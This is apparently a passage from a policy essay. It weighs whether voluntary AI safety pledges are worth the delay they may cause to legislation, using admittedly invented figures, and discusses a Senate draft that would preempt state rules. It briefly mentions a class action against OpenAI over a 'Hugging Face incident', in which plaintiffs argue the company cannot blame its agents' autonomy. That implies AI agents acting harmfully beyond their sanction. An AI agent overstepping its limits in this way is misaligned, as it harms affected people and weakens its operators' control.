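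A pledge can be worth having even if it delays the law. Suppose a law would halve the danger and would arrive in 24 months without the pledge, while a pledge made now would reduce the danger by 10 per cent until the law arrives. The pledge gains a 10 per cent reduction for 24 months. In each month of delay, the reduction is 10 per cent instead of 50 per cent, a loss of 40 percentage points. The gain therefore exceeds the loss if the delay is shorter than six months (24 × 10 ÷ 40).

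If the pledge reduced the danger by only 2 per cent, a delay of more than one month would outweigh it. These figures are invented, and the comparison holds only if the danger stays the same each month. If the danger is growing, as it probably is, the later months matter more and even a short delay does a lot of harm. A weak pledge is therefore worth making only if it barely hurts the prospects of legislation, while one that really restrains companies can be worth making even if it causes some delay.

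The effect of a delay also depends on what the delayed law would do. The Senate draft would have let federal officials block models, a power no state has, but it would also have overridden state laws. Delaying a federal bill that removed state rules and put little in their place would make the public safer. The state rules may already be having some effect. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and according to Duball, the plaintiffs rely partly on California's frontier AI act to argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

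Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, after the accord, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. Companies that expect a law have reason to develop practices that legislators could adopt, but they also have reason to offer something milder first. They could make their intentions easier to judge by giving a pledge an expiry date and naming the bill they would support in its place, but the accord's signatories did neither.
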